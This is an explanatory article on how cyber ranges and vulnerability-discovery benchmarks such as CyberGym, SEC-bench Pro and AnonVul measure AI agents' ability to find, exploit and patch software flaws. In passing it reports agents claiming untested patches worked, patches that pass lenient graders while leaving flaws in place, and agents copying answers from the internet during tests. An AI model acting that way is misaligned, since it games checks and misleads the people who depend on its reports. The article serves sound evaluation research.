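# Cyber ranges and vulnerability-discovery benchmarks as tests of AI agents

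## How finding a flaw differs from completing an attack

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by running commands and reading the results. The software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Because agents can write and run code, governments and researchers want to know how well they could break into computer systems, and they test this in two main ways. A vulnerability-discovery benchmark is a set of tasks that tests whether an agent can find, reproduce or demonstrate flaws in software. A cyber range is a simulated network of machines, services and accounts in which people or agents can rehearse attacks and measure how far they get. The two measure different abilities, and an agent may be strong in one and weak in the other, so neither score alone measures hacking ability in general.

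### The flaw and the network behind it

Alder Freight is an invented haulage company whose public website lets customers upload delivery notes. Its internal network, which can't be reached directly from the internet, contains forty office computers, a file server, a wiki, a backup machine and a database with every customer's contracts and bank details. An intruder who wants that database starts with only the website's address.

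Suppose that the program that reads the delivery notes mishandles one unusual kind of file. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A file that makes the program crash is a proof of concept, an input that shows the vulnerability is real. An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine that runs the website. Many inputs that crash a program don't give anyone control of it, so turning a proof of concept into an exploit can take a lot of work. A benchmark might give the agent the program's source code and count a crashing file as success.

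Any such test needs a verifier, the automatic check that decides whether the agent succeeded. For the crashing file, the verifier can run the program and see whether it crashes. On a range, the designers need some trace that only a successful intruder could produce. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a set of test networks and web applications from Fudan University, checks whether the agent can read a random string out of a database. To measure how far the agent has spread through a network, the benchmark checks markers on each machine, including a separate one that only an administrator can reach. For web applications, it also compares the flaw the agent used with a reference list, and gives no credit for a different flaw of the same type. A real intruder who used that different flaw would still have broken in, so a score depends on what the verifier accepts as well as on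 what the agent can do.

Without such a check, a list of reported flaws is hard to interpret. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a case study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how staff pointed AI models at the institute's own research platform. Reading source code was the method that took the least effort to set up, but it ended up requiring the most human time. It produced the largest number of reports that the models rated "high" or "critical", and an experienced engineer found that many of these problems were less serious than the models had suggested, or that nobody could exploit them in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and other parts of the code already guarded against others.

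### What an attack needs besides a flaw

Control of the web server gives the intruder at Alder Freight initial access, an attacker's first foothold inside the target network. The database is still several machines away, and the intruder does not yet know it exists. The intruder might find a password for the wiki in a settings file on the web server, and then a wiki page that names the account that makes the nightly backups. That account could open the backup machine, which could read the database. These ordered steps, from first contact with the network to the final objective, form an attack chain.

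Only the first step in this chain uses a flaw in a program. The others depend on exploring an unfamiliar network, using credentials that were left exposed, and moving from one machine to the next. The intruder also has to remember an account name from hours earlier and try something else when the first password has expired. Remembering is difficult for a language model because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes range attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), in which the scaffold condenses the earlier record so that the agent can continue.

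Agents that can exploit a flaw still fail at other parts of an attack. Liu and colleagues found that their agents spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have ranked the machines by likely value. In one range, the agents took over a company wiki but did not search it systematically for stored credentials, so they missed the route to the next two systems. Performance also varied between attempts. The strongest agent failed against one service with a standard tool, but in another attempt it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine.

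Criminals often divide the work, so an attacker who is good at getting in need not be good at what comes afterwards. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which draws on the security firm's investigations during 2025, describes groups that specialise in gaining a first foothold and then pass it to a second group. The median time between the first access and this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

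### Attacks without a new flaw

Intruders also commonly complete attacks without finding a flaw in software. Even if Alder Freight's website has no flaw at all, an intruder can log in if the office manager uses one password for everything and another company has leaked it. The same is true if the device that connects the office to the internet still has its factory password. An unchanged factory password is a vulnerability in the broad sense, because it is a flaw in configuration, but finding it takes none of the skill needed to find flaws in source code.

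Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of the breaches in the company's yearly study started with the exploitation of a vulnerability, which put this route ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. The study covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). Mandiant found a similar share, 32%, though its percentages include only cases with an identifiable entry point, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Vulnerability-discovery benchmarks most resemble breaches that start with an exploited vulnerability, but roughly two thirds of the cases in each collection started another way. Not all of the remaining third involved new discoveries, because attackers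 also exploit flaws that are already public.

Credentials matter more after the first step of an attack. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that credential abuse accounts for 13% of first steps in Verizon's data. According to a summary of the same study by Passwork, a vendor, credential abuse occurs at some point in 39% of breaches. All these figures describe 2025 or slightly earlier, before the latest AI models, and cheap automated discovery of flaws could well change these proportions.

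AI agents can already attack in this way. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) includes an exercise on a simulated company network whose weaknesses included default passwords and passwords shared across services. In the better of two sessions, the agent gained full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered, in a little over four hours. AISI ran an exercise on a staging copy of its own platform, which held no real data but was not a purpose-built range. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, a model chained five independent steps around a misconfiguration and reached other users' data, for less than £150 in computing costs. AISI's engineers could understand the path but found it unintuitive, and thought that a routine review would probably have missed it.

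### The arithmetic of a long chain

Length itself makes an attack difficult, even if every step is easy. Suppose an attack has N steps, the agent completes each one with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing all N steps is then p^N. The table uses 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, a simulated corporate attack in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

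| Success at each step | Whole chain, no retries | Whole chain, one independent retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |

The last column applies the same formula but allows one independent retry per step. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts then fails a step only if both attempts fail, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. It therefore completes each step 99% of the time, and its chance of completing all 32 steps is 0.99^32, or about 72%.

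Raising an agent's success rate at each step from 90% to 98% takes it from completing about one attack in thirty to completing one in two, though the improvement would look modest on a test of single steps. Recovery from failure helps even more. An agent with a 90% success rate and a second try at each step completes the chain more often than an agent with a 98% success rate and no second try. An agent can therefore have considerable skill at each step and still complete few attacks on a range, and a sudden rise in its completion rate need not mean that it has learned anything new.

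Real attacks break the assumptions behind this calculation in several ways. An attacker may have another route to the target. If the backup account at Alder Freight leads nowhere, an administrator's laptop may still give access to the database. An attacker may also be able to start over, and with twenty independent attempts at the 3% chain, the odds that at least one succeeds are roughly even.

Failures can also share a cause. An agent that misunderstands how the company's accounts work will fail wherever accounts matter, and it will fail again on a second try if it still has the same misunderstanding. In the extreme case, one misunderstanding ruins every step in 10% of attempts, and nothing else ever goes wrong. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time, but so does the whole chain, and retries add nothing. The simple formula would then greatly underestimate the chain's success rate and greatly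 overestimate the value of trying again. Steps also differ in difficulty. Thirty-one trivial steps and one that the agent manages 3% of the time give the same completion rate as the first row of the table.

An error can also cause a failure long after the agent makes it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on general research questions rather than hacking. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages may be imprecise. The sample also includes only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice a mistake and go on to succeed. The results do suggest that retrying the last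 step often won't fix a failed run, because the error occurred much earlier.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent's risk of failure stays the same throughout a long task. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizon of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Ord found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human work fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He changed his mind in February 2026, when his *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which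 the risk falls as the task proceeds.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that a curve of success against task length cannot support that conclusion. Some tasks are riskier per minute than others, and among very long tasks the successes come mostly from the less risky ones. The combined curve can therefore flatten even if the risk within every task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task help separate these explanations. Zhao's reanalysis of the older of two METR data releases is evidence against a level or falling average risk for five leading models. However, it rests on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and in the newer release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The formula p^N is best treated as a baseline, because nobody has yet established whether an agent far into a chain is more or less likely to fail at its next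 step.

### From training grounds to tests of AI

Cyber ranges existed long before AI agents could use them. The US defence research agency DARPA conceived the National Cyber Range early this century, when many defence leaders doubted that cyber operations were reliable and had no neutral way to evaluate the tools. Its planners modelled it on the Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin, where instruments record how units perform. They wanted fewer than 1,000 closely measured machines rather than a replica of the internet. The Department of Defense now uses the range and its successor sites for testing, mission rehearsal and training.

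Civilian ranges serve similar purposes. *Cyber Ranges*, a short guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes them as a safe and legal place to gain practical skills and test products. They may combine real and virtual equipment, and can include simulated traffic, web pages and email. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2015) recommended that assessors link an exercise's objectives to metrics, success criteria and things they can observe in the system, which is much the same problem that a verifier's designer faces.

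AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, first by questioning them in a chat window. It then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". These are narrow tasks, meaning short, self-contained security problems with a checkable answer. AISI points out that even the expert-level ones test particular skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. It added ranges for this reason.

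Capture-the-flag challenges have also become easier for the models. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) attempted challenges they had earlier given to human participants. Those participants had eight hours and the help of AI chatbots from August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. Using a coding agent and models available in April 2026, the researchers solved each challenge in under an hour and spent less than $20 in total. They concluded that such challenges may be approaching saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to tell strong systems apart, and that ranges of passive, vulnerable machines may soon follow. They recommend adding active defenders, which are people or systems that watch the network and respond to attacks as they happen. AISI's ranges had no active defenders when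 it evaluated Mythos Preview, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

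## Benchmarks built on known and planted flaws

People use "discovery" for at least four tasks that an AI agent can attempt on software. The agent can reproduce a flaw from a description, find a flaw without one, build an exploit, or write a patch, which is a code change that removes the flaw.

| Task | What the agent starts with | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing | The program's code and a description of the flaw | An input that triggers that flaw |
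| Finding | The code alone | An input that triggers a flaw |
| Exploiting | The code and a known flaw | Input or code that uses the flaw to gain something |
| Patching | The code and a known flaw, often with an input that triggers it | A change that removes the flaw and leaves the program working |

A score is hard to interpret without knowing which of these tasks it comes from. Many of the benchmarks use a verifier that looks for a crash, which makes testing easy but leaves out flaws that don't cause one.

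### Reproducing a described flaw

CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, mainly tests whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws. Wang, Shi and colleagues built its 1,507 tasks from flaws in 188 open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg (*CyberGym*, 2025). The developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models have used the benchmark.

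The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has searched open-source software for vulnerabilities since 2016. It uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching what it does. Many memory errors don't stop a program, so the service adds sanitizers, checks that crash the program and print an error report when it misuses memory. OSS-Fuzz keeps the input that caused each crash and later uses it to check whether the developers have fixed the flaw.

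Wang and colleagues used these records to identify the exact change that fixed each flaw. They searched the last day of changes before OSS-Fuzz registered the fix to find the first version that the saved input no longer crashed. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rewrite the developers' note on that change as a short description of the flaw. They dropped flaws that they could not reproduce and those whose notes were too vague or covered several fixes.

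In the standard task, the agent receives the description, the source code from before the fix and a running copy of the program. The median description has 24 words, while the median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code. The agent has to submit a proof of concept, and it can submit a file, see how the program responds and try again.

The verifier runs the file on two versions of the program, from just before and just after the fix. The file must crash the older version but not the newer one. Crashing the older version shows that the file triggers a flaw, and not crashing the newer one connects that crash to the flaw in the description, because the fix would probably not have stopped a crash with an unrelated cause.

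One of the tasks involves a program that reads MNG files, which store animated images. The task description named the faulty function and explained that the error occurs when a certain section of the file is too short. GPT-4.1, running in the OpenHands scaffold, searched the code for the names in the description and worked out the format the program expects for that section. It found a sample image among the project's test files and installed a missing tool to inspect it byte by byte. It then built an image with a valid opening and a section that was too short, but the program read the file without crashing. The agent added one byte and tried again, and this time it reproduced the flaw: the sanitizer detected that the program had read past the end of a block of memory. Each such success adds 1/1,507, or about 0.07 percentage points, to an agent's score.

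CyberGym has four difficulty levels, and higher levels give the agent more help. At Level 0 the agent gets only the code. Level 1, the standard task, adds a description of the flaw. Level 2 adds a record of where in the code the known input caused the crash. Level 3 adds the fix, which puts the agent in the position of an attacker after a developer has published a fix that many users have not yet installed. GPT-4.1 reproduced the intended flaw in 3.5% of tasks at Level 0 and about 9% at Level 1, and it did considerably better at Levels 2 and 3.

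Early scores at Level 1 were low. Claude Sonnet 4 led the first comparison on the full set with 17.9%, and GPT-5 later reached 22.0% on a random sample of 300 tasks when it could reason at length. Agents mostly solved tasks that needed very short files. In about two thirds of the tasks, the known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on only around 10% of these.

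These scores are now far out of date. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. In June, OpenAI reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, and 81.8% for the general model GPT-5.5. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. Several companies now claim more than 90%, according to depthfirst.

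Differences between scores this high are difficult to interpret. depthfirst examined failed tasks and found that some failures came from the grading or from descriptions that did not match the fix. The practical maximum is therefore below 100%, and a company that moves from 90% to 95% may mainly have tuned its agent to the benchmark. Scores near the maximum can also hide real differences in ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that scores were already close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them.

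### Finding a flaw without a description

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a harder benchmark from the Berkeley group, uses 920 flaws from 139 projects and gives the agent no description of them. The agent receives the code and the tools to build the program, and must find a flaw, produce an input that triggers a crash, and write a patch. The verifier checks that the patch stops the crash and that the program still passes its developers' tests. As a diagnostic, it also checks whether the patch stops the crash from the original OSS-Fuzz input, which shows whether the agent found the intended flaw. In a patch-only version, the agent starts with the OSS-Fuzz input and the crash report.

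| Model | Triggered a crash | Also wrote a valid patch | Found and patched the intended flaw | Patch-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% | 85.8% |

In the first three rows, each agent has $10 and 90 minutes per task. The models perform almost equally when given the flaw, but the best and worst are 28 percentage points apart when they have to find a flaw and trigger a crash. Price explains part of this gap, since Opus 4.6 costs more per token and nearly catches up with GPT-5.4 without the cost limit.

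About two thirds of GPT-5.4's successes involved a flaw other than the intended one. Shi and colleagues count these as valid, which is reasonable because the agent did find and fix a flaw. The figure that includes them is the relevant one for an attacker, since any flaw may be enough. If a software developer wants to know whether the agent would have caught a particular flaw, the relevant figure is the lower one, which counts only intended flaws.

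The researchers also tested second attempts with two earlier Claude models. Agents that failed a task and simply started over failed again in the great majority of cases, because they tended to repeat their mistakes. The earlier calculation assumed that retries are independent, so it is too optimistic for tasks like these. When given a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of what went wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its overall success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%.

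Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) ranks models by a single accuracy score for finding and patching security bugs, so readers cannot tell from the score whether an agent lost points by missing flaws or by writing bad patches. In November 2026, a model called Wonder led with 80.36%, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 77.98%.

Agents can also find zero-days, which are flaws that nobody knew about. Wang and colleagues ran two models on the current versions of 431 projects, with no descriptions. GPT-5 triggered 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 separate zero-days by hand. GPT-4.1 triggered 16 crashes and found 7 zero-days, 4 of which GPT-5 also found. Other zero-days turned up by accident during the ordinary benchmark runs, when an agent's file crashed a version of the program that it should not have crashed, bringing the total to 34. The researchers also found 18 cases in which the developers'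 original fix was incomplete.

### Building an exploit

A model that can trigger a flaw often cannot exploit it. GPT-5.5 scores 81.8% on CyberGym but only 25.95% on ExploitGym, a large benchmark that Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes as testing agents' ability to develop exploits. GPT-5.5-Cyber scores 85.6% and 39.5%, according to Neowin. The two benchmarks contain different flaws, so the extra work of building an exploit only partly explains the gap. OpenAI describes the tasks in ExploitBench as harder than ExploitGym's, with more of the software's defences switched on.

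Counts from a single project avoid the problem of comparing different flaws. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to examine the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports, based on the company's own figures, that the model flagged 2,308 potential flaws, reproduced 1,726 of them (about three quarters), and helped develop working exploits for 948. A headline about "thousands" of vulnerabilities could refer to any of these three quite different levels of proof.

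A case from Arizona State University shows why the last step, building a working exploit, can be so difficult. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and a fuzzer to find a Linux kernel flaw that had survived for more than four years. The flaw appears only when two parts of the kernel act in a particular order within a very short time. The agent worked out the cause from a crash report and wrote a proof of concept within several hours. It then tried for two days to build an exploit but failed because one of the kernel's defences stopped the program too early. It tried one published technique after another, including some that an expert could have ruled out at once. A human expert eventually saw that an unrelated part of the kernel could create the necessary delay, and the agent completed most of the remaining work with further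 guidance.

A crash benchmark would have counted this agent's work as a success after the first few hours. Bajaj and colleagues used a model from early 2026, so their experience is weak evidence of what the newest models can do alone.

### Writing a patch

Coding agents often score much higher on patching than on exploitation. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws for which companies or projects had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of them and exploited 32.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. The difference was smaller for the researchers' own agents, which patched 45–60% and exploited 40–67.5%, so the advantage in patching depends partly on the scaffold.

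High patching scores can also come from lenient grading. If the verifier only checks that the known input no longer causes a crash, an agent can pass by blocking that input and leaving the flaw in place. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University tested agents on 112 real bugs. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but its patches passed the project maintainers' own tests for the fix only about 61% of the time. One patch for a bug in the programming language PHP stopped the crash by rejecting any unusual input, including input that PHP is supposed to accept.

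Such a patch can be worse than none, because the developers will think the problem is solved. Shi and colleagues also saw patches that added a check at the point of the crash without fixing the underlying defect, though they describe these as a small fraction of the total. Their verifier counts such patches as successes if they pass every test. Company research reached a similar conclusion to the Northwestern study. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without also changing how the program behaved.

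Stricter tests can also reject correct fixes. In the Northwestern study, one agent wrote a correct fix along with a new test, and the benchmark marked the fix as a failure because the agent's test clashed with the maintainers' test file. Scores also depend on the instructions agents receive. When the researchers told agents how to build and test the code, the success rate on C and C++ bugs rose by 20 percentage points.

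### Building tasks automatically

A realistic task needs an old version of a program, the right tools to build it, an input that triggers the flaw and a working fix. Preparing these by hand is slow, which is partly why BountyBench has only 40 flaws. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used AI agents for most of the preparation.

The researchers started with 38,201 entries from a public database of known vulnerabilities and narrowed them to 898 candidates by selecting C and C++ projects with usable bug reports and sanitizer output. One agent then tried to build the program, a second to trigger the flaw and a third to assemble a working fix, while a manager agent checked their work and sent it back if necessary. The first agent succeeded in 81.7% of cases, the second in 39.4% of those, and the third in 69.2% of the cases the second had completed, which left 200 flaws, or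 22% of the candidates. By the researchers' accounting, the average cost was $0.87 per attempt. Two of them then inspected the results by hand. They removed fixes that people had posted in the bug reports, because an agent could have copied them.

In 2025, the best agents produced a valid proof of concept for 18.0% of the flaws and a valid patch for 34.0%. The set may be easier than a random sample of flaws, because it includes only flaws that an AI agent had managed to reproduce with the help of the full bug report.

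The same group's newer benchmark, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses far more complex software. It is built from 344 flaws. Of these, 137 are in the Linux kernel, 103 are in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 104 are in SpiderMonkey, which does the same in Mozilla's Firefox. Each of these programs has millions of lines of code.

SEC-bench Pro's tasks are longer because the agent has to write a program, in JavaScript for the browsers or in C for the kernel, that brings the target into exactly the right internal state before the flaw has any effect. In CyberGym, a small test program passes the agent's file straight to the code under test, so the agent can simply alter the file's bytes until something breaks. The agent also receives less help in SEC-bench Pro. The original SEC-bench supplied a sanitizer report, and CyberGym's descriptions often name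 the function at fault, which spares the agent much of the search.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 58% of the 344 tasks in Lee and colleagues' comparison, while the open-weight model GLM-5 solved only 13 of them. OpenAI later reported 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Penligent, a security vendor. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without the public version's safeguards, so they reflect what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get it to do. OpenAI also reported 63.1% for GPT-5.5, about five points above Lee and colleagues' result.

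SEC-bench Pro also replaces CyberGym's before-and-after rule. If an agent triggers the right flaw in a new way that the developers' fix doesn't cover, its file crashes the fixed version too, and CyberGym's rule rejects it. Lee and colleagues run each submission on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions, and a language model then judges whether the results point to the intended flaw. Against the researchers' reference answers, 99.1% of the submissions that this judge accepted were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of the correct ones. Because the judge is a language model, someone has to check its reliability again when the software or the agents change.

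### Flaws planted in real code

A benchmark of known flaws cannot be used to measure how many other flaws an agent missed, because nobody knows how many the code contains. Organisers who plant flaws can calculate what share of them an agent found. Because planted flaws are new, they also reduce contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains a test's answers or strong clues to them.

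DARPA used this method in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Teams entered automated systems to find and patch flaws that the organisers had inserted into real open-source software. Lee, Zhang and colleagues point out that the challenge used sanitizers to decide whether a system had found a flaw. Its way of judging findings was therefore similar to CyberGym's.

The AI Cyber Challenge had a predecessor, DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems had to find, prove and patch flaws without language models. According to Bajaj and colleagues, language models were still weak enough at the start of the AI Cyber Challenge that teams relied mainly on traditional techniques. By the final, the systems used much more AI.

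The finalists' systems also found 18 zero-days that nobody had planted, in open-source software that people use. Planted flaws may differ from natural ones, because whoever inserts a flaw chooses its type and place, and may choose ones that are unusually easy or hard to spot. The 18 zero-days show that the systems could also find flaws the organisers had not designed. The systems' success rate on natural flaws is unknown, because nobody knows how many they missed.

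### What crash verifiers measure

A crash verifier makes testing on this scale affordable. Running all of CyberGym cost Wang and colleagues about $3,000 in model fees, or around $2 per task, when they tested models without extended reasoning, and no expert had to read the answers. Anyone with the same file and the same versions of the program can repeat the check. The result also doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work, which is useful because Shi and colleagues saw agents claim that a patch had succeeded without having tested it.

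Some flaws, like the timing-dependent one in the Linux kernel, cause a crash only occasionally. A verifier that runs the input once could miss them. SEC-bench Pro's designers therefore ran each known input several times before admitting a flaw to the benchmark.

Many serious flaws never cause a crash. If Alder Freight's website let any customer read every other customer's contracts, it would do so without crashing, and a sanitizer would not detect the flaw. Sanitizers mainly detect memory errors in languages such as C and C++. Wang and colleagues cite reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which these errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. But a company whose main risk is its website would learn little from a CyberGym score. Zhang and colleagues included web flaws in BountyBench, and they had to write and check separate code to set up and verify their tasks.

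CyberGym is also biased because it contains only flaws that a fuzzer has already found. Agents that read code may be most useful where fuzzers do badly. Bajaj and colleagues describe a flaw in the core of Apple's operating systems in which a programmer had written a comparison the wrong way round, directly below a comment explaining what the code was supposed to do. Someone who reads the two together can easily see the mistake, but a fuzzer would have needed an elaborate set-up to trigger it. A benchmark drawn from OSS-Fuzz is unlikely to contain many such flaws, so it may understate what agents add to existing tools.

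The verifier also gives every crash the same weight. CyberGym's tasks include 28 types of crash, from errors that may let an attacker take over the program to errors that usually just stop it, so two agents with equal scores could have found flaws of very different severity. The score doesn't count false alarms either. An agent that submits one correct file after a dozen wrong ones gets full credit, while a security team would have had to investigate all thirteen. depthfirst argues that benchmarks should report the number of false positives for each confirmed flaw.

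Finally, a crash in a test program does not show that an attacker could reach the flaw in a deployed system. The delivery-note reader at Alder Freight might crash when a tester gives it a malformed file directly. If the website checks every upload and rejects such files, nobody outside the company can exploit the flaw by uploading one. The benchmark would still record a success, because it tests the program without the surrounding website and network.

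## Whether agents find flaws or remember them

The flaws in CyberGym were public before the benchmark existed, so a model's training data may have included descriptions of them. An agent that produces the right file may then be recalling the flaw, and its score would overstate how well it finds unreported flaws. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 are designed to prevent this. AnonVul hides the software's identity, and SWE-Test uses a question with no published answer.

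### How answers reach a model

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways a model can get an answer. A precaution against one often does not prevent the others.

| What gives the answer away | Example in a security test | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | The training data includes the task and its solution | Keep the tasks private |
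| The task's source | The training data includes the advisory behind the task | Control where the material comes from |
| A later outcome | The model knows that old code later proved faulty | Use flaws disclosed after training |
| A familiar pattern | The task is new but closely resembles many old ones | Rewrite the task or generate new versions |
| The test run | The agent finds a walkthrough online | Cut network access and read the agent's records |

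Private tasks block only the first route. Angulo and colleagues list cybersecurity among the fields where a benchmark built on public evidence is contaminated from the start, because its designers rely on a public record for the right answer.

The last route is looking up the answer during the test, which doesn't involve training. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records of agents working on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions. It found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with an answer from the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. NIST suggests that developers share solutions only on request, which makes them harder to look up and keeps them out of training data.

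Benchmarks often use recent flaws because models are less likely to have seen them in training. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for simulated attacks, compares the date of each public flaw with the end of each model's training data. Depending on the model, between 94 and 219 of its 291 flaws were disclosed too late for training or never entered the public database. But Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, point out that using recent flaws only delays contamination, since later models will have been trained on text about them.

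Another precaution is to include safe code that resembles faulty code. *RealVuln* (2026) describes 120 such traps in a benchmark of public projects. Remembering that a file contains a flaw does not help a model decide which other parts of the file are safe.

It is unclear how much contamination inflates scores. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models in security, found the problem in 57% of the papers it covered. However, a search of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, found nothing related to PrimeVul, one of the best-known collections of flaws. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports that models made reasoning errors about as often on flaws published after their training as on earlier ones. Contamination therefore can't fully explain those errors, but the comparison doesn't show whether memory helped the models reach the right verdict.

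### Flaws without a product name

A business-logic flaw lets users break a rule about who may do what. For example, it might let Alder Freight's customers read one another's contracts. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built AnonVul at Johns Hopkins University from 132 such flaws in open-source software, all disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026.

One of the flaws was in Graylog, a program for managing log files. Ordinary users may create access tokens, which work much like passwords, but only for their own accounts. Graylog checked whether the user was allowed to create tokens but not whose account the token was for, so an ordinary user could obtain an administrator's token. The server sends the same kind of reply to permitted and forbidden requests, so no crash or error message reveals the flaw.

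The researchers removed names, version numbers and advisory numbers from everything the agent could see. They also changed details, such as web addresses and port numbers, that could identify a product in combination. For example, they renamed Graylog "operations-console", rewrote one address and disguised 13 other details. Automated checks searched the source code and then the running program for remaining clues. The roles, permissions and workflows stayed the same, and the researchers replayed a known exploit to confirm that the flaw was still there.

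AnonVul's verifier checks the running application for the forbidden result. For Graylog, it checks who made the request, who owns the new token and whether the token is real. For other tasks, it may look for a change in stored data or for protected information in a reply. Before admitting a task, the researchers confirmed that the known exploit triggered the verifier on the faulty version but not on the patched one. They later reviewed the records of every attempt and found no wrong verdicts.

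Each agent had one attempt at each flaw with only the running application and another with the source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 23.11% of its attempts overall, 19.70% without the code and 26.52% with it. Together, the six agents found 63 of the 132 flaws. In 34.59% of failed attempts, the agent did not work out the rule that the application was supposed to enforce, which was the most common reason for failure.

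The 23.11% measures discovery of one particular flaw per task. On Gitea, a program for hosting code, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in one attempt and got no credit because none was the intended one. The score is also weak evidence about the newest models. The researchers gave agents, including two newer ones, up to an hour and $50 for each attempt at one of ten unsolved flaws. Of 160 planned attempts, 8 succeeded. GPT-6 Astra refused the task in all 20 of its attempts, so it has no score.

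### What the names were worth

To measure the effect of anonymity, Yang and colleagues restored the product names and versions for 20 of the flaws but still withheld the advisories. Six agents in two settings made 240 attempts under each condition. They succeeded 51 times (21.25%) without the names and versions and 98 times (40.83%) with them.

That figure describes the 20 flaws and can't be applied to the other 112. The researchers chose the 20 for a balanced spread of successes and failures in the main experiment, and they were easier than average. Without names, agents succeeded in 21.25% of attempts on them, compared with 14.58% on the full benchmark. A hint probably helps most when an agent can almost succeed without it, and no agent succeeded on 69 of the 132 flaws. If names helped with these 20 flaws and no others, the 47 extra successes would raise the overall rate across 1,584 attempts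 by only 3 percentage points.

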